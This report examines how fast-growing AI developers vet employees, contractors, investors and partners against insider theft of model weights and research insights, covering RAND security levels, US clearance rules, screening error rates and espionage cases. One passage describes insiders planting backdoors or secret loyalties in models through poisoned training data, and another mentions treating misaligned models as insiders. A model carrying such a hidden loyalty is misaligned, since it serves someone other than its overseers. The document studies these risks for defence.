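# Vetting staff and partners at fast-growing AI companies

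## What vetting protects and who gets vetted

Vetting means checking a person's or an organisation's identity, record, ties and reliability to decide what access to give them. Governments vet officials who handle secrets, and banks vet staff who handle money. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of the day, now face the same problem. They hold things that competitors and foreign states would pay or spy for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are among the best known, have all warned staff about espionage, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in October 2026.

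Access is the practical ability to see, copy, change or use something sensitive, whatever a person's job title. An insider is anyone with authorised access, including employees, contractors and partners' staff, and the term implies no wrongdoing. *Reducing Insider Risk*, by CPNI, the government agency that then advised UK organisations on protective security, defines an insider more narrowly as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. The broader sense suits vetting better because a company has to decide whom to admit before it knows who would misuse their access.

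### What a hostile insider could do

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Many of a developer's safeguards, such as filters, account bans and the company's own fear of lawsuits, are outside the weights and would not constrain a thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says stolen weights pose similar risks to weights that developers publish on purpose, but potentially without any of the mitigations. The defender has one advantage, because weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few guarded servers.

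Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes methods for designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run, and making it run faster or better in use. Such methods are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model straight away, whereas a thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen insight but can then apply it to every later model they train.

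An insider can also leak an insight without copying any files. Some of the most valuable insights fit into a few sentences, and experts at a RAND workshop said that one could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They ranked the recruitment and manipulation of people as the most serious class of threat. The ranking reflects where these 20 specialists, consulted in 2025, expect losses, rather than a count of past losses.

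An insider with access to unreleased models may not need to steal anything to cause harm. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how frontier developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters on public models. An employee with access to one could misuse it to plan a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon.

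The systems that train models are a target for sabotage. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish attacks that make a model worse at its job from attacks that plant hidden behaviour in it. The hidden behaviour may be a backdoor, which stays inactive until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, sets it off. The most ambitious version is a secret loyalty, which is a hidden commitment by a person or an AI system to serve someone other than the organisation they appear to serve. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models are not yet capable enough to scheme on an attacker's behalf, though they expect this could change soon. Backdoors are already practical. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can attempt this too, by placing malicious text on public web pages,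 but as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out, insiders don't need to break in because they already have legitimate access to the data and systems.

The least technical asset that vetting protects is the company's strategic plans, which cover what it will research next, whom it will buy and when it will release products. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, in October 2026 over a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", and he is charged with illegal recording, not trade-secret theft. If the allegation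 is true, the target was conversation among executives, which securing the weights would not have protected.

### Competence, access limits and monitoring

Companies run several other processes alongside vetting, and it is easy to credit one with the work of another.

Hiring interviews test whether a candidate can do the job, but they reveal little about whom the candidate is working for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list "candidate placement" among the methods open to a capable adversary. An intelligence service trains its own people until they are strong applicants for sensitive roles, then has them apply. A demanding technical interview is no defence against this method, because the planted candidate has prepared for it.

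Limits on access reduce what any insider can reach, whether or not the person is trustworthy. The main form is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires. A developer might keep the team designing new model architectures apart from the team that processes training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as the central principle for protecting insights. It works even when nobody knows who the spy is, because a planted employee who gets hired can reach only one compartment. It also makes vetting cheaper, since fewer people need the deepest checks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the 2024 RAND report made reducing the number of authorised people a priority for protecting weights.

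Monitoring means observing what people do once they have access. Software can raise an alert when what a researcher opens departs from their usual pattern. In the Alfozan case, OpenAI found the device and then, by its own account, used its models to work out where it had come from and which employee had planted it. That investigation began after the act, whereas vetting would have meant assessing the employee beforehand.

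Delaney and colleagues separate security vetting from access controls and monitoring by sorting the evidence on insider threats under means, motive and opportunity. They put vetting under motive and the other two under opportunity. In practice, vetting and monitoring overlap. In one of the stricter measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a security team correlates building-entry logs, travel to high-risk places and unusual meetings. This is monitoring, but an odd result would prompt a review of whether the person should keep their access, which is a vetting decision.

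### Before hiring, before access, and continuously

A company can vet someone before hiring them, before granting them specific access, or repeatedly for as long as they stay. British government guidance makes a similar division. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) has separate standards for screening, ongoing personnel security and monitoring workers.

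The most familiar checks happen before hiring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce screening of new hires in sensitive roles at the third of their five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and ordinary disgruntled staff. They introduce checks before granting access only at the fifth level, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At that level, they call for specific insights to be handled by staff who have government clearance or have passed an equivalent check. Moving to a more sensitive project would trigger such a check even for an engineer with six blameless years at the company.

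Continuous vetting means repeated or automatic checks after a person has been admitted. *Ongoing Personnel Security guidance*, from NPSA, the agency that succeeded CPNI, justifies it on the grounds that people, their circumstances and their attitudes change. Some insiders join with hostile intent, while others become a threat later, after a debt, a grievance or an approach from outside. Screening before admission can at best catch people who already have something to find.

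The dates in the best-documented AI case fit this pattern. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and the U.S. Department of Justice dated the start of his alleged theft of AI trade secrets to about May 2022. A court convicted him in January 2026. These dates don't establish when he formed the intention to steal, so a clean result from Google's original checks may have been correct in 2019.

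### Who asks for access

Vetting should cover executives as well as other employees. Executives often set the security rules, but they also receive slides and briefings that combine plans and research results otherwise kept in separate compartments. The groups to vet also include contractors, who range from engineers working in the company's codebase to caterers, and outside testers, who examine models for dangerous abilities, often before release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before OpenAI launched it, according to Delaney and colleagues.

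Some suppliers can reach a developer's models, internal data or hardware. In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Everyone else used the most capable models through an API, which lets a customer send requests to a model without having a copy of it. Any Microsoft employee who could reach the weights was therefore an insider to OpenAI, even though OpenAI had never interviewed them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also name more ordinary vendors such as Slack, GitHub and Notion, whose services process messages, code and notes that may contain insights. Chip suppliers pose a risk even without an account on the developer's network, because someone could tamper with their equipment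 at the factory or in transit.

Investors seek information about the business and sometimes a say in how it is run. Customers of restricted models want to use systems that the developer considers too dangerous for general sale. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small set of cybersecurity partners for this reason, so choosing the partners was a safety measure.

A developer that supplies a government gives access to officials whom it may have no practical way to vet. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models running on classified US military networks, and cites reports that the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, uses limited-release models to look for software vulnerabilities. The paper also argues that organisations should treat the models themselves as insiders. That would involve testing and controlling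 software, which falls outside vetting as defined above because vetting applies to people and organisations.

### The cleaner and the investor

A cleaner with no login and no technical role can still read and photograph any diagrams that research teams leave on whiteboards, and that may be enough to leak an insight. The cleaner therefore has access if access is defined by what a person is practically able to do. The official US definitions that Pistillo and colleagues collect support this view, since they count authorised entry to a facility alongside access to information and networks.

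Attackers posing as janitors once installed devices to record keystrokes at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They also cite a 2016 experiment across 46 companies in which hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around offices, and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. A cleaner still may not need the same checks as an engineer who handles weights. Companies can match the depth of vetting to what a person can reach, and sometimes removing the access is easier than checking the person. OpenAI, for example, tells staff to wipe their whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are compromised, Mint reports.

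An investor is harder to classify if it has no login and no right to enter the building, but owns enough shares to influence who sits on the board. It still partly fits the definition, because any director it appoints will read board papers and so have access to strategic plans. The investor may also gain access later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe "organizational leverage attacks", in which an adversary makes an investment or grant that looks innocent, then uses the financial or legal hold to force its way in. Checking an investor's ties and sources of money before accepting the investment is therefore ordinary vetting, even though the investor is not yet an insider.

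A company also has good reason to vet an investor who never wants to see anything and only votes to replace the chief executive with someone who will run the company differently. The company is giving that investor control, and stretching the word "access" to cover this would make the word useless.

### Having access and having control

Control of an AI system means deciding what it learns to do, who may use it and when it stops. A customer using a model through an API has access but almost no control, since the developer can alter the model or cut the customer off. The investor above may have control but almost no access. A thief who copies the weights has both access to and control of that copy, and the developer cannot shut it off.

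A secret loyalty is more troubling. If an insider managed to plant one in a model during training, the model would still serve them even if they later failed a check, lost every login and left the company.

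## How employees are screened and how their access is graded

Employers filling sensitive jobs usually run cheap checks on everyone first, then slower and more intrusive ones on people who will have more access. Banks and defence contractors have done this for decades. Frontier AI developers can do the same, though they have published little about how they do it.

### From application to decision

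The employer first checks the applicant's identity by inspecting a passport or similar document, and confirms that they may legally work in the country. This catches people who apply under a false or borrowed name, but not a spy who applies under their own. It still matters because a criminal-record search under the wrong name won't find the applicant's own record.

Next, the employer contacts universities and former employers. These checks reveal invented degrees, and may also reveal a dismissal the applicant left out or a year they cannot account for. For a frontier developer, the most serious omission is probably a job the applicant still holds, for example at a start-up with foreign backing. It is also among the hardest to find, since the applicant won't list that employer.

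A criminal-record search finds convictions in the places it covers, so it misses a thief who was never caught. If a researcher has studied in three countries, the employer may be able to search only one country's records properly.

Governments publish lists of people and organisations under sanctions or export restrictions, and software can check a name against all of them in seconds. These searches can also show that an applicant studied or worked at a listed university or company. Common names produce false matches, which someone has to clear by hand.

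Applicants choose referees who like them, so the referees mostly praise them. An employer learns more from former colleagues the applicant did not name, particularly about how the applicant handled confidential work and behaved when leaving the job.

Questions about foreign ties need more care. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the US national-security law site Just Security, bases its questions on US arms export rules. Under those rules, nationality alone does not bar a person from controlled material. An employer can screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, which means regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, ongoing business or financial ties, or other conduct that suggests the person might pass material on. Debts belong in the same review, since an outsider could offer to pay them off.

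A company can ask applicants about these matters directly in a written questionnaire. An investigator can then verify the answers, and the company can use them later if an applicant lied. A lie about a hidden business is easier to prove, and to dismiss someone for, than an intention to steal.

After screening a candidate, the company can hire them, reject them, hire them into a role with less access, or keep them off one project until it has resolved a question. It helps if someone other than the hiring manager decides, because a manager who has spent months trying to fill the post may be too ready to approve a candidate.

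Vetting continues after admission. The US government automatically searches criminal, financial and other records on people who hold security clearances, the formal permissions to see classified information. A company can buy some of these checks commercially but cannot search intelligence files, so it depends more on periodic rescreening and on what staff report about themselves and each other. RAND (2024) cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data from their employers. In almost 40 percent of those cases, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. That figure covers only the guilty, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees also struck their colleagues as odd. The same problem of error rates affects every step above.

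### How the US government judges what it finds

When vetting someone, learning that they have a cousin in Shanghai or an unpaid loan is easier than deciding whether it should count against them. Since 2017, US officials have made these judgments under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), the rulebook for deciding who may hold a clearance.

SEAD-4's 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Foreign influence concerns ties that somebody could use to pressure the person, while foreign preference concerns conduct that suggests the person puts another country's interests first.

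Each guideline lists a concern, the facts that could raise it and the facts that could ease it. Unpaid debts, for instance, raise a concern because people under financial strain may act improperly for money, and because the debts may be a sign of poor self-control. The concern is smaller if the debts came from a divorce or a medical emergency and the person is repaying them responsibly. The official then considers the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old they were at the time, whether they have changed and how vulnerable they are to coercion. If doubt remains, the official must put national security first and refuse the clearance.

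That last rule is harder on a company than on a government, which has decided it can turn away many reliable people for each spy it avoids. A developer competing for a few hundred specialists will find it hard to replace each one it wrongly rejects. Nor do all 13 guidelines suit a private employer. Questions about allegiance to the United States make little sense for a lawful foreign employee, and a company that asked about psychological conditions or sexual behaviour would soon run into employment and privacy law. Just Security proposes that companies adapt only some factors, such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, and apply them only to their most sensitive roles.

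### One scheme applied to three jobs

The government also grades positions by the damage their holders could do, and sets the depth of each investigation accordingly. A Just Security article on foreign employees and export law recommends that AI companies do the same, and its reasoning applies to anyone. An access tier is a group of roles with the same level of access and the same depth of vetting.

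For example, a designer who works on a chatbot's billing page uses the same models as the public and cannot access research code. Under this scheme she needs only status and list screening, in which the company establishes her citizenship or immigration status and checks her name against the restricted lists. Her employer would presumably run ordinary pre-employment checks too.

The second employee is a biologist who tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon. He cannot copy the model, but its answers to his questions may be information that export law controls. He warrants a review of substantive contacts. In other industries, access logs show who opened which stored file, but a model produces new information on demand, so Just Security recommends logging employees' prompts and the model's answers.

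The third is an infrastructure engineer who can move raw weights between data centres. Few people can do this or switch off a model's safeguards. The article recommends assessing those who can on SEAD-4 factors, using a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

Suppose each of the three has a brother at a state-owned company in a country whose intelligence services target AI firms. The company never learns about the designer's brother and doesn't need to. The biologist's brother comes up in the contacts review, and the company asks him how often they speak and whether money passes between them. He most likely keeps his job, perhaps with some weapons-related tests reassigned. The engineer's brother raises a question of foreign influence, so the company will want to know whether she disclosed him unprompted and whether either of them depends on the other. It might clear her or give her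 a post where she never handles weights alone.

Screening employees by access tier fails if the tiers don't match what people can actually reach. For example, a designer may be vetted only for design work but still be able to open research code through a shared repository such as OpenAI's.

### Five levels for weights and five for insights

Just Security grades jobs by the harm an employee could do, while RAND's two frameworks grade whole companies by the attacker each company aims to stop. The first framework, from 2024, covers model weights and draws on interviews with 32 experts, including senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The second, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, extended it to algorithmic insights in July 2026. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and each insight level also includes those from the weight level of the same number. The table gives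 the parts of the frameworks that concern people.

| Level and attacker | Weights: RAND | Insights: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1: amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff; basic training | No further personnel measure |
| 2: professional opportunists | Access can include the full development team; regular training and phishing drills | Informal need-to-know sharing; formal exit procedures |
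| 3: crime syndicates and ordinary insiders | Background checks for all; screening every six months for people with access; caps on numbers; two approvals for sensitive code | Screening for relevant roles; formal compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements |
| 4: most state operations | Two-tier insider programme; occasional integrity tests; a delay before sensitive code changes take effect | Two people for the most sensitive insights; reporting of relationships; approval of travel |
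| 5: top-priority state operations | Supervised access for everyone; several approvals before information leaves an isolated network | Government clearance or an equivalent; one compartment per person; two people for each transfer |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at level two, but does not count them among the attackers that level two should stop. The biggest change comes at level three, which adds the background checks and limits how many people can access the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. All permissions lapse unless someone renews them.

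The restricted channel makes companies less dependent on vetting, because it is a good defence against a single spy whom screening missed, though a poor one against a large conspiracy. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. If the weights fill one terabyte, a researcher who used the whole allowance for theft would need 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, and fifty conspirators would need 20 months. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief can store each weight less precisely or take only part of the model. On that assumption, the single researcher would need about eight years and the fifty would need two months.

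Two-person approval means a lone thief must recruit an accomplice or fool a colleague. At level three for weights, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and copying the weights in full requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of information security. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the rule with a "force submit" button or by opening the files directly. At level four, a proposed change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours. Without that delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose a malicious change at midnight and approve it five minutes later.

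The two-person rule is weaker for insights than for files or locked rooms, because a researcher who understands a training method can describe it to a friend without a second person's approval. This is probably why the insights framework relies so heavily on compartments. A company at level three keeps a list of named people for each compartment and gives the compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. At level four, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At level five, staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, and moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period.

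Vetting becomes more personal at the upper levels. At level four for weights, RAND recommends one insider programme for everybody on the internal network and a stricter one for people with direct access to the weights, modelled on the US Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. It also recommends occasional integrity tests, though it acknowledges that it is unclear how well they predict misconduct and that there is better evidence that they deter it. For insights at the same level, staff with the most sensitive access must disclose every relationship that could create a conflict or expose them to coercion. People with powerful access must take holidays and rotate duties, so that a stand-in might notice anything strange.

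Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not expect vetting to find every planted employee. They say such employees are difficult to detect at level four, and that government clearance at level five is a more direct but still imperfect defence.

Experts disagreed about much of this. Some of those interviewed for the weights framework said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed even more about the top levels. One view was that level three would stop every attacker, and another was that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The caps of 100, 50 and 20 are therefore best read as considered judgements rather than experimental findings.

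### The SL5 Task Force's standard

RAND described level five and said that no company could yet reach it. The SL5 Task Force, hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, is trying to turn that description into a standard that engineers can build to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a working group on personnel security alongside those for machines, networks, software and supply chains.

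The first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare, so that companies could reach level five by 2028 or 2029 if they needed to. Like Just Security's scheme, it ties the depth of vetting to access, with the strictest requirements for people allowed unescorted into the area where the weights are kept. The task force is developing two ways to vet them. In one, a government partner investigates and judges staff under its own rules. In the other, the company vets staff itself, using five tiers of sensitivity. It rescreens people every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest, and also when they move to a more sensitive role or monitoring turns up a reason to.

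This is less frequent than the screening every six months that RAND recommends at level three, even though level three is meant to stop much weaker attackers. The difference may matter less than it seems, because an alert can prompt a new check at any time. A government can also search intelligence records that no company can see. The task force treats vetting at the highest tiers as an open research problem.

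### What the higher levels cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to add little burden. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at level three, when they can't use their own laptops for research or plug in a USB drive, and a colleague in another compartment may no longer be allowed to tell them what she is working on.

Restricting access to model weights makes some safety research harder. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally give the user full access to the weights, which RAND's third level forbids outside an isolated network. Researchers would have to rebuild the tools or work inside such a network. Companies would also have to pay for a security team, which level three sets at a minimum of two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. A company of 4,000 would need 200.

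At level four, the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work, and staff need approval for some foreign trips. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Developers handling sensitive insights also cannot use coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. At level five, staff cannot work on insights remotely and may have to live on or beside the site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it particularly difficult to confine each person to one compartment, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas.

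Level five also reduces openness by restricting the chosen insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. A company that had recruited internationally would have to move some of its researchers off their own projects.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed on the facts. Both those who wanted strict measures and those who stressed the drawbacks accepted that the threat was real and the drawbacks were serious. They disagreed about whether protecting a given insight is worth the disruption. Under the framework, each company decides this for itself, and it can compromise by applying level four to its weights and level two to its insights.

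### What developers say they do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the published safety policies of 12 companies as of December 2025. Eleven of the policies address securing model weights. The passages it quotes on this subject from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not commit to background checks, rescreening at a stated interval or a numerical cap on access.

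Anthropic's policy at that time, version 2.2, had a security standard called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of danger. The standard was meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including "internal employees". But in May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed it to exclude insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard would therefore not cover theft by the infrastructure engineer in the example above, although she is the employee best placed to steal a model. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy as version 3.0, in force from February 2026, so the 2025 wording may not describe what the company does now.

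Google DeepMind comes closest to a vetting commitment. Its framework recommends security levels in line with RAND's, and RAND's level three includes background checks. But the framework recommends level three only for models that have substantially accelerated AI research. For models that give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it recommends level two, which in RAND's scheme does not account for insiders. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends level four and adds that the whole field would have to adopt it. Google DeepMind also expects the concrete measures behind each level to change, so referring to RAND's levels does not commit the company to any particular check.

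OpenAI's framework requires access management, operational security and auditing for models that reach its "High" threshold. Meta's framework limits access to a core research team for high-risk models and to "a small number of experts" for critical ones, but does not specify the number. xAI says it already has security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. An employee acting alone is a non-state actor, but the passage does not mention employees.

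California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the cybersecurity practices they use to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". A company could therefore describe its encryption and access controls without explaining how it screens anyone.

All of this is stated policy. METR compares documents and does not inspect the companies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for plans to audit the security programme, including independent validation of its risk assessment and tests by outside experts. But as far as the public record shows, no outside auditor has reported on how any of the five companies screens its staff, how many applicants it rejects or how often it revokes access.

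### Hiring from the intelligence services

Recruitment offers some indirect evidence of what companies are doing. The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes AI firms hiring former intelligence officers to guard against espionage. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, told Reuters that counter-intelligence recruitment is new at frontier AI firms and that more explicit roles have appeared in the last couple of years. Most of the salaries range from $200,000 to about $500,000.

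OpenAI was advertising for a senior global security investigator, with counter-intelligence as a key skill. Investigators with that skill could strengthen vetting directly, since they know how spies approach potential recruits and which answers need a follow-up question. Anthropic wanted an engineer to track sophisticated adversaries, and described itself in the advertisement as "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for states and advanced criminals. That job sounds closer to monitoring outside attackers.

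The best-known appointees are further removed from daily screening. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, joined the national security advisory council that Anthropic launched in August 2025. These appointments show that the companies take the threat seriously, or want governments to see that they do, but not how they screen ordinary engineers who apply for jobs.

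Experienced investigators may also find the most senior people the hardest to vet. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, estimated that 90 percent of the companies he knows completely ignore the risk of a spy compromising an executive. The recruiter Kathy Lavinder told Reuters that security teams "don't have a veto" and that "executives will do what executives want to do." At RAND's fourth level, the security team can veto decisions about products, networks and the working environment, but it has no such power over a chief executive's private life.

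## What screening can and cannot detect

Checks on staff cost money and turn away some good applicants, so it matters how many hostile insiders they find. There are four arguments that they find very few, all partly true but much truer of some kinds of insider than of others. First, hostile insiders are rare, so almost everyone a check flags will be innocent. Second, the warning signs are weak, because honest people show them too. Third, many insiders turn hostile only after they join, when the hiring check is over. Fourth, those who arrive with a plan can prepare for the check.

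### Five hostile employees among 5,000

Suppose a company of 5,000 has five employees who intend harm, and it runs a check that flags 80 percent of such people and 5 percent of everyone else. The check flags four of the five, along with about 250 of the other 4,995 employees. Only about 1.6 percent of those flagged intend harm. The fifth employee who intends harm passes the check, as do about 4,745 honest colleagues.

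The 250 are false positives, trustworthy people whom the check wrongly flags. They far outnumber the real cases because 5 percent of a large group is many more people than 80 percent of a tiny one. A flag is still informative. Before the check, the odds that any given employee meant harm were 1 to 999. The check is 16 times as likely to flag a hostile employee as an honest one (80 percent against 5), so a flag multiplies the odds by 16, to about 1 to 62. That justifies looking at someone more closely, but it falls far short of justifying dismissal.

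The company could run a second check on the 254. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about three of the four hostile employees and 12 or 13 of the honest ones. About one in five of the people flagged twice would then be a real threat. The second check would also miss another hostile employee, bringing the total missed to two of the five. But independent mistakes are hard to arrange. If the first check flagged an engineer because her parents run a business abroad, an interview about foreign relatives will probably flag her again.

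These results depend on the assumption that one employee in 1,000 is hostile, and nobody knows the true rate at AI companies. Mint reports that Randy Watt said after the arrest at OpenAI that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he was guessing, and his firm sells security assessments.

The rate is probably much higher for North Korean operatives. According to TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam*, the US Treasury estimates that American companies have thousands of them on their payrolls, and the security firm CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that one North Korean group infiltrated in 2025. If one in 20 applicants for a remote programming job were an impostor, the same check run on 5,000 applicants would flag 200 impostors and about 238 honest people, so nearly half of the people flagged would be impostors.

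### The polygraph calculation

The 80 and 5 percent figures above are invented, because no frontier developer is known to have published error rates for its checks. They are also generous. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a similar calculation for the polygraph, which measures heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The calculation assumed 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An agency can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

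| Check | Staff | Flagged | Hostile and flagged | Hostile and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5,000 | 254 | 4 | 1 |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
| Polygraph set to spare loyal staff | 10,000 | 41 | 2 | 8 |

On the sensitive setting, the agency would have to investigate 1,598 loyal employees to find eight of the ten spies. On the strict setting, it would judge more than 99.5 percent of its staff correctly but miss eight of the spies. A test that passed everybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for judging a screening test, and a company buying a check should ask for its false-positive and false-negative rates.

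The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening could not achieve even an accuracy index of 0.90. It estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening asks broader questions, such as whether someone has ever disclosed a secret improperly. An honest person may not know the answer and may worry about it, whereas someone asked whether he took a certain file home yesterday knows what a truthful answer would be. The council concluded that polygraph screening gave the US Department of Energy an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats.

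The council advised agencies that used polygraphs anyway to treat a failed result as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against the employee. Doctors can use a rough screening test because they have a more accurate one for the patients it flags, but the council found no such follow-up test for polygraphs. A claimed degree is easier to check, because a company can call the university.

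### When spies become spies

The US Defense Department's personnel security research centre keeps a database of known American spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to describe 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 percent acted only or mainly for money and 35 percent out of loyalty to another country or cause. Disgruntlement was the main motive for 15 percent, and a wish to please somebody for 10 percent.

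A credit check and questions about foreign ties can reveal signs of the two most common motives for betrayal, but plenty of honest people have debts and relatives abroad. Heuer makes a similar point about stress in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, a post-Cold War US government text. Most people at some time face a financial crisis, a failed marriage or a perceived injustice at work, and most of them cope. Heuer thinks betrayal also requires an opportunity, a motive, weakened inhibitions and a triggering event. An employer who investigates an applicant's finances still can't detect a trigger that is five years away.

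Clearance rules put a lot of weight on vulnerability to pressure, yet Herbig's figures show that coercion was not the main motive of any of the 141 people who began spying from 1980 onwards. Blackmail may be a poor way to recruit spies, or clearance checks may already have removed the people most open to it. The database fits both explanations because it contains only spies who got in, not the people whom agencies turned away.

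The studies suggest that spies more often developed hostile intent after the government first cleared them than had it already, but they give less support for a specific figure. According to *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014), organisations rarely hire someone who is hiding a plan to spy, and more often a person's later circumstances make spying attractive. Herbig's tables show whether people held a clearance when they started spying, but not what they intended when they first received it.

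Age gives a rough clue to whether people turned before or after they were hired. In the group that began in 1990 or later, 51 percent were 40 or older when they started and only 16 percent were under 30. Most had probably worked for years before they betrayed anyone, though a person can also join an agency at 45 already intending to betray it. If three of the five hostile employees in the worked example turned only after they joined, even a perfect hiring check would find just two.

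In exceptional cases, people have agreed or offered to spy before they had access to secrets. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she started work for the US government in 1989. She recruited another student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years. In 1985, Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered East Germany and the Soviet Union secrets he did not yet have, planning to start spying when his clearance came through. Investigators caught him in a sting.

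A check also can't catch people it doesn't cover. In Herbig's recent group, 43 percent held no clearance when they began, partly because the database now includes crimes, such as export violations, that don't require one. But it also includes Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a company that transcribed congressional testimony. Two months into the job, he took classified pages he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviet military office in Washington. He had no clearance because he had been judged unsuitable after losing a job as an FBI clerk and going through several years of drug rehabilitation, but his messenger job still gave him access to classified material.

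### Preparing for the check

Velazquez and Montes travelled secretly to Cuba in 1985, where their training included practice polygraphs. It is unclear how much this helps. The National Research Council found that some people could beat the test in the laboratory by controlling their thoughts or bodies. It worried most about serious adversaries with the motive and money to learn how. If those methods work outside the laboratory, the polygraph is least reliable on the people it is meant to catch.

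Adversaries can prepare to defeat particular checks, but each one takes resources to defeat. A forged passport won't help an applicant whose former colleague remembers them being dismissed for theft. A planted engineer with a real career can pass a reference check but takes years to prepare, so the easiest approach is to use someone else's history.

### The impostor at Exabeam

In the summer of 2025, Exabeam, a cybersecurity company, hired a remote worker who turned out to be a North Korean operative. He did very well in the technical interview and test. The interviewers suspected he was using an AI tool to help answer questions on video, but they still made an offer. He then used forged papers in a real person's name to pass a background check and the I-9, the US check of identity and right to work.

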